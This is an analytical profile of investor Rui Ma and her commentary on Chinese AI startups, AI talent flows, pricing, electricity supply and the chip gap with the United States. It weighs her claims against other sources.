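# Rui Ma's commentary on Chinese AI startups, industry and policy

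## Who Rui Ma is and how she studies Chinese technology

Rui Ma is an investor and analyst who explains Chinese technology companies to investors, executives and general readers outside China. She works from the San Francisco Bay Area and travels to China every quarter. In 2018 she founded Tech Buzz China, which started with a podcast and now publishes a newsletter, sells research and takes groups to visit Chinese companies. It used to devote much of its coverage to online shopping and delivery, but now mostly covers artificial intelligence and robotics. Foreign demand for such guidance has grown since early 2025, when the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released an AI model that rivalled leading American ones at a far lower reported cost.

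Much of Ma's commentary is based on what she saw or heard as a guest of the companies she writes about. Its reliability depends partly on how those visits work and what she checks her observations against.

### From investment banking to Tech Buzz China

Ma earned a degree in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, then went into finance. According to ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, she spent a decade in private equity and mergers at Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and the Raine Group, working in both Silicon Valley and China. The venture capital firm NFX's investor directory lists her as the partner for Greater China at 500 Startups from 2013 to 2016. That fund backs very early-stage companies, so she had seen businesses at most stages before she began explaining them to the public.

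Ma described how the podcast Tech Buzz China began in an interview from about 2021, Telum Media's *Telum Talks To... Rui Ma, Co-Host, Tech Buzz China*. She had suggested to the founder of Pandaily, an English-language site on Chinese technology, that he start a podcast. Many months later he had found nobody to present it and asked her. She and her co-host, Ying-Ying Lu, scripted each fortnightly episode in advance. Ma did not consider herself "a typical journalist" because she broke no news, her sources mostly spoke off the record, and her research resembled what she would do on a company before investing in it. She allowed consultants and advisers on the show but not company representatives, because she worried about objectivity. In her present work, by contrast, companies act as hosts.

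Ma stepped back in early 2023 because she wanted more time for early-stage investing. Tech Buzz China relaunched its paid newsletter with two colleagues, Ed Sander and Freya Zhang, as the main writers, while Ma helped choose topics and did the final editing. In *Mapping the China AI Ecosystem with Rui Ma*, she told the podcast host Bernard Leong (2026) that she had also spent two years overseeing sales and some operations at a small AI startup in Silicon Valley. The startup was probably Alphawatch.AI, since The Why Podcast's *Tech in China* (2023) introduced her as its chief operating officer that October. The job gave her some experience of trying to sell AI to businesses, which is relevant when she writes about whether they will pay for it.

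### What she publishes now

Her main outlet is Tech Buzz China Insider, a newsletter on Substack. Reletter's *Tech Buzz China Insider*, a newsletter directory entry, listed 205 issues and "hundreds of paid subscribers" in spring 2026. The newsletter alternates free articles with paid ones of 6,000 to 10,000 words, and a subscription cost $25 a month at the 2023 relaunch. Ma also writes a free personal newsletter, which had six posts when Reletter's *Rui's Substack* listed it. She describes it there as the product of frequent trips, close reading and long-running conversations. On X she posts shorter comments and shares other people's figures, such as the bank Macquarie's estimate of how much electricity the United States and China plan to supply for AI.

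Forecasts in Tech Buzz China's newsletter are not necessarily Ma's own, even when they appear under her name. Tech Buzz China's *Forget the Leaderboard* (2026) carries only the organisation's name. Ma (2026), in *WAIC 2026*, shares the byline with Tech Buzz China, though the text sometimes uses the first person. Ma (2026), in *China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Ready*, signs her introduction and argues in her own voice throughout. Weijin Research also writes for the newsletter. Some posts under Ma's name report other people's opinions, such as one on what leading Chinese scientists expect the world to look like by 2049.

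The podcast appears to have ended, though Tech Buzz China may never have announced it. A copy of the company's home page from about mid-2026 lists articles, commissioned reports, trips and data products, but no podcast. Ma still talks on other people's podcasts, where she has made several of her fuller statements about AI.

### From shopping apps to artificial intelligence

Ma told Leong that in 2023 at least half of Tech Buzz China's research concerned e-commerce, including platforms for ordering local goods and services. By October 2026 it covered "almost exclusively" AI and robotics, with some research on new energy and a little on semiconductors where they relate to AI. She says the focus changed because these sectors excite investors and the companies now going public come from them.

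"Almost exclusively" is a slight exaggeration. Of the five latest issues that Reletter listed in spring 2026, four dealt with AI or robots and one with the price war among grocery-delivery companies. The July issue still opened with items on the carmaker BYD and the warehouse chain Sam's Club. But her focus has shifted toward where money is being invested, as one would expect from an analyst whose readers are largely investors.

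A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can use to build many different products. A lab is a company, or a team inside one, that trains such models. When a lab releases an open-weight model, it publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines.

AI models read and write text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Labs charge by the token, so the price of a million tokens roughly indicates what machine intelligence costs. Compute means processing capacity, mainly AI chips, which labs need both to train models and to run them for customers. Chinese labs are short of compute, partly because the United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) treats the shortage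 as real but finds that Chinese companies are adapting to it.

### Visits, reading and counting

Ma spends two to four weeks in China each quarter, partly to keep up with developments and partly because Tech Buzz China takes investors and executives to meet companies there. She told Leong that most of these clients come because Chinese companies affect their own industries, wherever the clients invest, rather than to look for shares to buy.

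The groups on Ma's China trips are small, and their schedules are full. In late July 2025 she led AI founders and investors from Silicon Valley, Europe and India to Shanghai for the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC). Jiang (2025) reports in *What Silicon Valley Learned in Shanghai* that the delegation also held private meetings with venture capital firms and met companies ranging from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to startups less than a year old. Two trips in April 2026 took about 30 people from more than ten countries to Shanghai, Liuzhou, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, where they spent about half their time on robotics. A private investor commissioned another trip for a group of energy executives and investors, who visited six factories and spent two full days in the battery-making city of Liyang.

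Ma's frequent return visits are probably the best feature of her method. She saw robotics companies in September 2025, January 2026 and April 2026, so she could say which abilities had improved and which had not. She scores demonstrations on how well the robot controls its own body, how much it does without human direction, and how well it handles objects around it. Using all three helps her avoid overrating feats like backflips, which are impressive to watch but require little autonomy or object handling.

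She is less precise about scale. In April 2026 she wrote that activity in the sector felt as if it had jumped "by an order of magnitude" in a few months, an impression that others can't check. They can check the exhibitor count at WAIC that July, when more than 200 exhibitors showed embodied AI, which acts through robots and other machines, up from just over 80 a year earlier. That increase of about two and a half times is far less than tenfold, but it doesn't refute her impression, because the two measure different things over different periods.

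Trade fairs let Ma see companies that a single host could not show her. She writes that she learned the most in April from a Shenzhen robotics conference where nearly 400 companies exhibited. She also went to WAIC to see the makers of large AI computing systems, who are much harder to meet than the labs that build models.

Between trips, Tech Buzz China does desk research. When it relaunched, it promised articles based on interviews from Six Degrees Intelligence, a firm that connects researchers with industry insiders for a fee, and on Chinese-language technology media that English-language outlets often overlook. In 2026 its *Research log* included entries drawn from the Chinese business site 36Kr. The organisation has also begun to collect its own data through a tracker of humanoid robot companies, an index of listed companies that depend on AI in the physical world, and the China AI Atlas,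 a guide to the main labs. It labels the Atlas an alpha product with uneven sources.

Ma also gets figures from partners. At WAIC 2026, the Shenzhen Robotics Association surveyed 119 people in the industry and gave her the results. Of those who answered, 57% called most of the demonstrations fairly ordinary, even though an association of robot makers might prefer good news. The result matched Ma's own view of the exhibition floor and is stronger evidence than her view alone, although people at a conference side event are not a random sample.

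### What a guided visit can hide

The first limit on Ma's evidence is confidentiality. Ma writes that much of what companies told the April groups was "explicitly confidential", so she offers impressions and takeaways instead of quotations. Her podcast sources also spoke off the record, and expert interviews like the Six Degrees ones are proprietary. Readers therefore often get her conclusions without the evidence behind them and have to judge her track record instead.

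Ma's hosts also want to look good. Chinese companies build elaborate exhibition halls, in a format she says they borrowed largely from Japan, because officials, customers and investors visit so often. Some now charge the public for entry. One electric-car plant on her April route has enough staff to receive a busload of visitors every 30 minutes. She thinks the halls serve a political purpose as well as a commercial one, by making people comfortable with new technology and proud of the industry behind it. Another visitor, writing on a Fudan University site, describes a government-backed incubator in Shanghai where guests open the doors by pressing their palms against a giant silicon chip, which glows.

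A rehearsed tour shows what a company wants outsiders to believe, and a production line is hard to fake. The tour is much weaker evidence about things the company would rather not show, such as orders that fell through or machines that sit idle. Even agreed meetings may not happen as planned. At one well-known robotics company, the investment and strategy staff who had agreed to meet Ma's group were away visiting local governments, so three departments passed the group along before the head of government affairs received them.

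Ma also has money at stake. Tech Buzz China sells subscriptions, commissioned reports and trips. It suspended open-enrolment trips for the rest of 2026 but continued to offer bespoke ones. A competitor, ChoZan, charges $9,888 for six days in December 2026, according to its *China Innovation Tour to Shenzhen & Guangzhou*. She also helps lead Youth Tech China Trek, a separate programme that costs $2,500 per teenager and $1,900 per accompanying adult. The programme's sales copy, in *The Summer That Changes How You See the World*, is much less sober than her newsletter. It promises "tech that doesn't exist anywhere else" and lists driverless cars first, although robotaxis also carry passengers in San Francisco.

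These interests give Ma reason to find China important and hard to understand from a distance, but they probably do not push her to call every Chinese product good. Her April newsletter has "Aren't Ready" in its title, and she reports plenty of waste and hype. *Inside China's Real Advantage*, her post on the Liyang trip, begins by arguing that most visitors never see the part of Chinese industry that matters and ends by advertising trips to see it. She may be right, but the argument also helps sell her trips. She also needs companies to receive her next group, which gives her some reason to be gentle with them. In the April newsletter, she names the company whose robots moved best but not the one that shuffled her group between departments, though one newsletter is not enough to establish a pattern.

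Readers weighing Ma's praise of a company would also want to know whether she or her co-investors own part of it. In 2022 ChinaFile reported that she ran the TBC Syndicate, which invested in startups with links to Chinese technology or ideas taken from it. In early 2023 she was still deciding what form the syndicate should take next, and promised newsletter members the first chance to invest alongside her. Its present state is unclear.

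Ma herself warned in a post after the Liyang trip that "street-level observation is a poor substitute for data." Shanghai had seemed more muted to her than she remembered, but a younger friend who had recently left the city thought its energy was fine and told Ma she had not been where young people went. Ma concluded that both could be true and treated such impressions as background. But she applies the warning only to streets, shopping malls and the public mood. In the same post, she draws firm conclusions about how Chinese manufacturing works from six factories on one itinerary, supported by some figures on local output. Factories are better evidence than malls, but her conclusions still depend just as much on which ones she visited.

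Another writer who toured Chinese labs in spring 2026 was more guarded. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* covers nine days at companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba Cloud, and says early on that the sources were "doing their best to make a favorable impression". The group met only a few people at each company, and some meetings were in formal conference rooms where nobody could raise a sensitive question. The visitors also discovered that their tour was being used for publicity. The Beijing News covered it and quoted an unnamed source who called it a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad. Ma tells her readers about the showrooms, but her trip reports say less about how companies benefit from hosting her own groups.

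The Lingua Sinica writer still thought there was no substitute for visiting in person, and the best evidence on that tour came from questions the hosts had not prepared for. At a Shenzhen company that sells AI toys and wearable devices, the writer asked the head of public relations how many AI products she had at home. She had two fluffy toys and a translator. Ma's groups have had similar experiences. In Liuzhou, they tried repeatedly guiding a robot by hand through a factory task so that it could learn the movement, and found this much harder than it looked.

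## Her account of China's AI companies and the money behind them

Tech Buzz China's main claim about Chinese AI labs is that they run different kinds of business, so ranking their models on standard tests is a poor guide to how the companies will do. It made this argument in May 2026 when it launched the China AI Atlas, its free guide to the labs, their researchers and their investors. The team wrote the launch article, but Ma took the same approach when she described the labs to Leong that October, sorting them by strategy.

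### Ten labs and five questions

The Atlas covers twelve labs. Ten still train frontier models, which are close to the most capable AI models available, and two have stopped. Tech Buzz China compares the ten on distribution (how a lab reaches its users), commercialisation (who pays), compute, talent and the role of any parent company. It treats benchmark scores as one more fact about each business.

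Five of the ten teams belong to large consumer companies and can put a new model into an app that hundreds of millions of people already open every day. The other five are stand-alone labs that have to find their own users, win business customers one at a time, or sell through another company's cloud service and give up part of the margin. The funding figures below come from Tech Buzz China's *Funding raised*, a page of the Atlas.

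| Lab | Main business | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| **Stand-alone** | | |
| DeepSeek | Open reasoning models, low-cost training | $7.35 billion (rumoured or pending) |
| Moonshot | Kimi assistant, long documents, open models | $3.9 billion in six months |
| StepFun | Models for text, images and sound, increasingly on devices | Over $3.2 billion |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Business customers and state-linked projects | About $2.0 billion |
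| MiniMax | Consumer apps, characters, voice and video | About $1.8 billion |
| **Inside a platform** | | |
| Doubao and Seed (ByteDance) | Consumer assistant, video, cloud | Internal |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Open models and cloud services for developers | Internal |
| Hunyuan (Tencent) | Models for WeChat, cloud and games | Internal |
| MiMo (Xiaomi) | Models for phones and cars | Internal |
| LongCat (Meituan) | Models for local services | Internal |
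| **No longer at the frontier** | | |
| Baichuan | Healthcare | About $1.0 billion |
| 01.AI | Some remaining business customers | About $0.3 billion |

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, is Tech Buzz China's main example of the advantage of owning distribution. Its video model Seedance 2.0 has over 80% of China's AI-video market, measured by daily compute, against about 14% for Kuaishou's Kling and 4% for Alibaba's Wanxiang. People make a clip in CapCut, the ByteDance editing app already on their phones, and post it on Douyin, and ByteDance learns from how they use both. In April Alibaba unveiled another video model, Happy Horse, which beat Seedance in some analyses, according to Fortune (2026). In late May, Tech Buzz China still put ByteDance's share at over 80%. That fits the argument about distribution, though only a few weeks had passed.

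Other companies can limit ByteDance's reach by restricting its Doubao agent, software that carries out tasks for a user, inside their apps. WeChat, Taobao and Alipay have all done so.

The stand-alone labs also depend on the platforms for money. WireScreen (2026), which traces company ownership, found that Tencent had invested in all five of the startups it calls China's "AI tigers" and Alibaba in three. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder in MiniMax, with 12.6%. So Tencent or Alibaba can lose customers to a startup and still profit from its success. A table of competing models cannot show this, but the Atlas records these investments.

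### DeepSeek V4 and what followed

Tech Buzz China tests its argument against one day of stock trading. On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model. Within hours, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, both recently listed, fell about 9%, although Hong Kong's Hang Seng rose that day. Investors seem to have decided that DeepSeek had pulled ahead, but V4 ranked fourteenth on the coding benchmark Code Arena, behind models from Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba.

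Tech Buzz China thought the investors had misread the release, and J.P. Morgan also called the sell-off an overreaction. V4 showed that Huawei's Ascend chips could run a model of that size for customers. Every Chinese lab is short of compute, so all of them, including the two whose shares fell, stood to gain from a domestic source.

Zhipu's shares recovered. By mid-July they had risen over 1,100%, Fortune reported, and at times the company was worth more than a trillion Hong Kong dollars ($127.6 billion), about 1,200 times its revenue of $106 million the year before. V4 evidently did Zhipu no lasting harm. It is harder to tell whether V4 helped, because Zhipu released its own strong coding model, GLM-5.2, in June, and such a high valuation probably reflects excitement about AI more than anyone's supply of chips.

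Then Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July, and Zhipu's shares fell 40% in two days. This second fall counts against the advice to forget the leaderboard. A stand-alone lab has no popular app, so it has to attract customers largely through the quality and price of its model. Moonshot has done so abroad. The American coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, and the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi K2.6 some of its simpler work, according to Fortune. Benchmarks are therefore probably more useful for judging Moonshot or Zhipu than for judging ByteDance. The way Tech Buzz China divides the labs supports this conclusion, although its headline does not.

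The compute shortage also continued after V4. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. DeepSeek had shown that Chinese chips were adequate, but labs still could not get enough of them.

Ma appears to have made only brief public remarks about Moonshot. The Atlas profiles the company, nicknaming it "Long Window" because Kimi can work with very long texts, and the May article mentions Kimi K2.6 as one of the models that outranked V4. Ma co-signed the article on the Shanghai AI conference a week after K3's release, but it is about industrial strategy. She seems to have given no extended judgement of K3, the most talked-about Chinese model of the summer.

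### Where the researchers come from

About 63% of the researchers in the Atlas have a link to a Chinese school in their record, which Tech Buzz China calls a "China-school signal". DeepSeek's core researchers all studied in China. The strongest foreign link is with Microsoft Research Asia, which is in Beijing and employs mostly Chinese researchers. Tech Buzz China concludes that China has a deep pool of mostly home-grown AI talent.

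The 63% describes a small group. Tech Buzz China's *China AI is moving the frontier. Here's who to know*, the directory of people in the Atlas, ranks 61 researchers, founders and executives, so the figure would mean about 38 of them. The team chose them for their prominence and works from public CVs, which often have gaps, so some of the other 37% may have studied in China too.

A hand-built collection like this is most useful for following careers. It shows, for example, that former DeepSeek staff now lead work at ByteDance and Xiaomi, and that Tsinghua University has more links to the labs than the next three universities combined. It cannot show what share of all Chinese AI researchers trained in China. Tech Buzz China's team advises readers in *Key takeaways* to "treat counts as directional".

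The other prominent figure, that about 79% of researchers with Chinese PhDs are now in China, comes from a much bigger sample. The China Research Collective, a partner in the project, analysed 10,969 researchers with Chinese affiliations who had published at any of three leading AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. Some of the results, published in Tech Buzz China's *Talent Flow View*, fit poorly with the newsletter's description of a "largely self-sustaining domestic system". Of the 1,480 people in the sample who finished a PhD in 2025, 596 (40%) did so in China. Most of that year's group therefore trained abroad, unless the analysts could not determine where many of the others studied.

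The newsletter also overstates what the sample shows about growth. It says the domestic pipeline has grown about 7.9 times since 2015, but the Atlas page gives that figure for the whole group, including people with foreign PhDs, between 2015 and 2023. Even that figure may be too high, because someone who graduated in 2015 enters the sample only if they were still publishing at these conferences in 2020 or later, while recent graduates have had little time to stop publishing.

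Tech Buzz China argues that people who leave for a foreign PhD tend to come back after seven to ten years, so low return rates among recent graduates do not mean that China has lost them. Outside evidence only partly supports this. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. Six years is slightly shorter than the proposed delay, but some of the 100 had presumably been abroad well before 2019, so one might have expected more of them to leave. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* covers science and engineering as a whole, and reports that the share of Chinese graduates with American doctorates who were still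 in the United States five years later has fallen from over 90% to roughly 83%.

The evidence is stronger for the home-grown part of the argument. Sheehan and Zhuang also found signs that more top researchers now stay in China from the start, though they call the data limited. Even a few returns can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten, came back after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot.

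### Why Chinese AI is cheap

Ma told Leong that China is trying to make machine intelligence "too cheap to meter", partly because its customers will not pay much. Incomes are far lower than in many developed countries, and manufacturing is a larger part of the economy. Her AI Proem interview, *Investment themes from China's internet era to AI era*, includes a segment on the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots, headed "Willingness to pay for LLMs isn't there". According to Leong's summary, Ma argues that low prices come from "brutal domestic competition" rather than a plan to export.

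Another investor's visit in September 2026 supports the first half of this and complicates the second. Huxiu's *美国投资人走进中国AI* (2026) is a Chinese digest of field notes by an American-born investor who takes neither side and works at DCM, a venture firm active in both countries. He found hundreds of labs poaching each other's researchers and releasing models every month while making little profit. The Chinese term for this is involution, competition so intense that it harms the competitors. But people in the industry also told him that all the effort would be wasted without foreign sales. MiniMax already earns more than 60% of its revenue abroad.

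The two accounts are compatible if Ma is explaining why prices first fell. On that reading, firms cut prices to survive at home, found that they still could not make money there, and looked for customers elsewhere. Chinese labs still need foreign customers, even if the price cuts were "not an export plan". Fortune also counts the small pool of profits at home among the reasons Chinese AI companies look to global markets for revenue.

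Selling abroad is not simple for these companies either. Open-weight models spread quickly, and a lab short of chips benefits when other companies supply the computing. But the DCM investor points out that when Americans use a Chinese model through an American hosting company such as Fireworks, the lab that trained it earns nothing. He reports that Zhipu and Moonshot have begun to attach revenue thresholds to their open releases.

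Domestic competition does not explain every price. DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by 75% from June 2026, and Tech Buzz China thought the main purpose was to prove that Chinese chips and storage work at scale. Moonshot went the other way. Fortune's July comparison gives these prices for a million tokens of output:

| Model | Price |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.2 | $4.40 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | $15 |
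| Anthropic Fable (US) | $50 |

K3 costs about 17 times as much as V4 and was popular enough to exhaust Moonshot's capacity. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) quoted an expert who saw it as a risky attempt to escape Chinese models' reputation as "a cheap alternative". If Moonshot can keep charging that much, Ma's explanation will apply to less of the market than it did a year ago.

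### The companies that are not chasing AGI

Ma also points out that not every Chinese AI company is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work people do. StepFun is moving towards models that run on phones and other devices. Baichuan has shifted its focus from general language models to medicine. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, gave up training frontier models, and Alibaba took over its model and infrastructure teams.

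These cases show that not every Chinese AI company is running the same race as OpenAI, but they are weaker evidence about what the companies wanted. Baichuan and 01.AI both entered the race and left it, perhaps because they could no longer afford it. StepFun is still one of the Atlas's ten active frontier labs, and selling software for phones does not rule out a larger goal. DeepSeek does aim at AGI. The journalist Lily Yu interviewed its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and an introduction to the English translation describes that ambition as shaping the lab's research.

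### Would Chinese investors have paid for ChatGPT?

Ma has offered two explanations of why ChatGPT came from the United States. She gave one in April 2023, five months after its release, on Analyse Asia's *The Evolution of Tech Giants in China 2023 with Rui Ma* (2023). She said she had asked people connected with several top Chinese labs, and they all answered that OpenAI itself "probably had no idea what was going to happen". The technology had needed a lot of investment before anyone knew what would come of it.

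By October 2026 she was placing more weight on the investors. She argued to Leong that ChatGPT could not have come from China because investors there would not fund undefined research for years. She also pointed to the pressure to preserve public money. This explanation is her own and is easier to test than the 2023 version, which was mostly a report of what insiders had told her. Those insiders had just missed a breakthrough, so they had some reason to call it unforeseeable.

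Other observers of Chinese technology agree with her about the period before ChatGPT. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, recalled OpenAI's Sam Altman telling an audience that the company had no idea how it might make money. ChinaTalk judged that Chinese venture capitalists would never have accepted that answer, even from someone with Altman's record. Altman's American audience laughed at it, though, so the two countries may differ less than this suggests, and the United States needed only a few backers willing to take the risk. Grace Shao, who advised on the Atlas, said in Analyse Asia's *The Truth About China's Generative AI Revolution Nobody Talks About* that Chinese founders have to prove a concept before they can raise money for it. She said many AI startups raised little until DeepSeek's success in early 2025.

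DeepSeek is a counterexample, since its early money was Chinese and funded open-ended research. Liang co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015 and began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, which acquaintances saw as a quirky hobby, according to Fortune (2025). He launched DeepSeek in 2023. In a May interview that year, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said the new company's models had no direct connection with finance.

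But Liang was spending his own firm's money and did not have to persuade a venture fund, which fits Ma's view of the funds. He bought chips before ChatGPT existed, but he founded DeepSeek after OpenAI had shown that large language models could succeed, which further limits the example. His case refutes the claim that nobody in China would finance such work, but it does little to undermine the narrower claim about professional investors.

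The funding boom of 2026 is harder to reconcile with her argument, at least as a description of the present. DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion in June, when China was producing a new unicorn, a private startup worth at least $1 billion, every five days, according to *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026). Its backers included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a national AI investment fund. Fortune reported in July that DeepSeek's managers, while seeking more money, had told potential investors they would put groundbreaking research ahead of short-term commercialisation. By October the company was nevertheless raising at least $12 billion more with Tencent's support, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026).

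Public money has also come in. Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, named state funds from Beijing and Shanghai among Moonshot's new shareholders in May. WireScreen traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, including the national pension fund, all investing through other funds or partnerships. If the managers of this money are under pressure not to lose it, they would probably wait to invest until a company has proved itself. Moonshot already had more than $200 million in annual recurring revenue by its May funding round.

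The boom therefore shows that Chinese investors will now pay for long research at companies with a record of success, in a field others have shown to be valuable. They may still be unwilling to back an idea as unproven as OpenAI's was. Jiemian's *Investors flock to WAIC as China's next AI start-ups take shape* found capital readily available in July for "fashionable" AI projects, and unproven ideas are usually not fashionable.

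Money may also no longer be the main obstacle. The DCM investor heard estimates that the United States has more than ten times the effective compute of all Chinese labs combined, and concluded that the Chinese labs cannot spare the compute for exploratory training runs that might fail. This shortage cannot explain why China did not produce ChatGPT, because Liang could buy thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, before American export limits. But it could stop a well-funded Chinese lab from making the next discovery of that kind.

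## Electricity, chips and robots in the competition with the United States

Ma reached her widest audience with a post about electricity. After taking a group round China's AI companies in the summer of 2025, she wrote on X that people there considered energy a "solved problem". In the United States, by contrast, AI companies' plans faced disputes over data centres and the power grid. On 14 August, Fortune published a story built around the post, Roytburg's (2025) *AI experts return from China stunned*, whose headline added that "the race may already be over".

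Neither of Roytburg's two main sources went that far. Ma said that she was not an energy expert and had formed her view from meetings and conversations with insiders. Most of the argument about the grid came from David Fishman, who studies China's electricity sector and commented only on energy infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *AI experts warn that China is miles ahead of the US* then retold the Fortune story, but added that many Chinese data centres sit idle or underused. That doesn't contradict what Ma wrote about electricity, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that electricity decides the race.

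Ma drew the same distinction herself in a follow-up post on 11 September, calling abundant electricity necessary but "not sufficient to win". Using a Huawei white paper, she described what else a data centre needs. A rack of AI chips used to draw 20 to 50 kilowatts and now often draws 100 or more, so operators struggle to supply enough power to one hall and remove the heat. They also need a network fast enough to keep the chips busy. Her list did not include the quality of the chips themselves, where Huawei is weakest.

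Later that year, Ma turned to chips in *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, which introduces a translated article by Weijin Research. The article argues that the United States is short of electricity, while China has plenty but its own chips use a lot of it for each unit of computing. Ma was also more careful by then about the original claim, writing that China had "effectively" solved its power problem "at least for the near term".

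### How much power each country is adding

Ma's main evidence on supply is the Macquarie estimate she had shared on X. Through 2030, the bank expects AI in China to need power equal to only 1–5% of what the country added over the past five years. The equivalent figure for the United States is 50–70%.

China added 429 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51 GW, according to Weijin Research. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Ma's summary dates these figures to 2023, but Weijin Research's article came out in November 2025 and gives them for "last year".

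Capacity is the most a power plant can produce at any moment, and few plants run at that level all the time. Solar panels do so only in strong sunshine, and much of what China builds is solar or wind. The new plants will therefore produce less than 429 GW on average. According to Global Neighbours' *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, China used more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, and consumption grows by about 5% a year. Each year's growth equals about 57 GW running day and night, which is still enormous. Fishman puts China's reserve margin, its capacity beyond peak demand, at 80–100% or more, against about 15% for a typical American regional grid. The same caution may apply to his figure for China.

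Other analysts broadly agree with Ma. In *China could be the 'big winner' in the AI race*, Gordon (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that China will have about 400 GW of spare power capacity by 2030, three times what all the world's data centres will need. In the United States, utilities hesitate to build for demand that might disappear if AI turns out to be a bubble, and large customers hesitate to sign long contracts in case cheaper energy comes along.

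### What the electricity for one calculation costs

Weijin Research worked through an example to see whether cheap Chinese electricity makes up for inefficient Chinese chips. It compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of Huawei's Ascend chips, with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips. Huawei's system has about 1.7 times the computing power but uses 3.9 times the energy. The table gives energy per operation in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and its last row is calculated from the two above it.

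| | Huawei system in China | Nvidia system in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation | 1.87 pJ | 0.81 pJ |
| Electricity price per kWh | 5.6 cents | 9.1 cents |
| Electricity cost of a billion billion operations | 2.91 cents | 2.05 cents |

Huawei's system uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation as the American one, but its electricity is priced at about 0.6 times the American rate, so the electricity for each operation costs about 1.4 times as much. Near its end, the article misstates this as China using "about 140% more electricity per FLOP" (a FLOP is one operation). The system uses 130% more electricity, and its electricity cost is 140% *of* the American system's, or about 40% more. Ma's own summary is correct, but one of her readers still commented on a "140% cost penalty".

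The example also depends on a subsidised electricity price of 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is available only to data centres that use domestic chips in designated regions. Elsewhere in the same article, Weijin Research puts a big cloud company's annual electricity bill for a one-gigawatt data centre at 8–9 billion yuan. Even if the centre ran at full load all year, the company would pay around 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, Huawei's system would cost about three and a half times as much to power as Nvidia's, instead of 1.4 times.

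Baidu's chief financial officer told an investor conference that electricity can make up about 35% of the cost of running a model, Gordon reported. At that share, a 40% higher electricity bill would raise the total cost by perhaps 12–15%. Many Chinese companies could probably absorb that increase, but getting enough chips is a larger problem for them.

### Is the chip gap closing?

In her newsletter on the April 2026 trips, Ma wrote that the United States still had "a clear semiconductor advantage". She thought the next six to twelve months should show whether the gap was widening, narrowing or "becoming more uneven across the stack". This was more a question than a forecast, since those outcomes cover nearly every possibility. The twelve months are not yet over, but as of December 2026 "more uneven" fits best.

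Huawei had launched its Ascend 950PR chip in March. TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026) reported Huawei's claim that an accelerator card built on the chip was about 2.8 times as powerful as Nvidia's H20. The H20 is easy to beat because Nvidia had weakened it to comply with American export rules. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, says the less restricted H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20.

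Huawei has gained customers at home. Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). But politics explains much of this, so market share is a poor measure of how good Huawei's chips are. Washington restricts what Nvidia may sell, and Beijing requires approval for imports and promotes local chips. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Nvidia's H200 chips did not reach ByteDance and Tencent until August, and then only in limited numbers. In November, a day after new American export rules came out, Nvidia announced that it would stop selling them in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

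*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises a more direct comparison by the research group Epoch AI. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million, and each of Nvidia's best chips performs roughly seven times as many calculations per second as Huawei's. Huawei's chips will therefore provide about one twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's. In December 2025, McGuire estimated the gap per chip at about five times. He used a different measure and argues for keeping export controls, but the two estimates together suggest that the gap has not narrowed.

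Forecasts for 2027 depend on which of Huawei's plans one uses. Epoch AI's full report projects that the gap per chip will grow to 17.5 times, apparently by comparing Nvidia's new Rubin chip with Huawei's existing Ascend 950. *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Huawei has since moved its Ascend 960DT forward to early 2027. It had planned to release the 960 at the end of that year. On Huawei's earlier specifications, Rubin would be about nine times as powerful as the 960. Somala and Bye describe revised plans for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, up from the fourfold improvement implied by the earlier plans. If Huawei meets the new targets, the gap might stay near its present size. Somala and Bye still expect the company to remain about four years behind until 2030.

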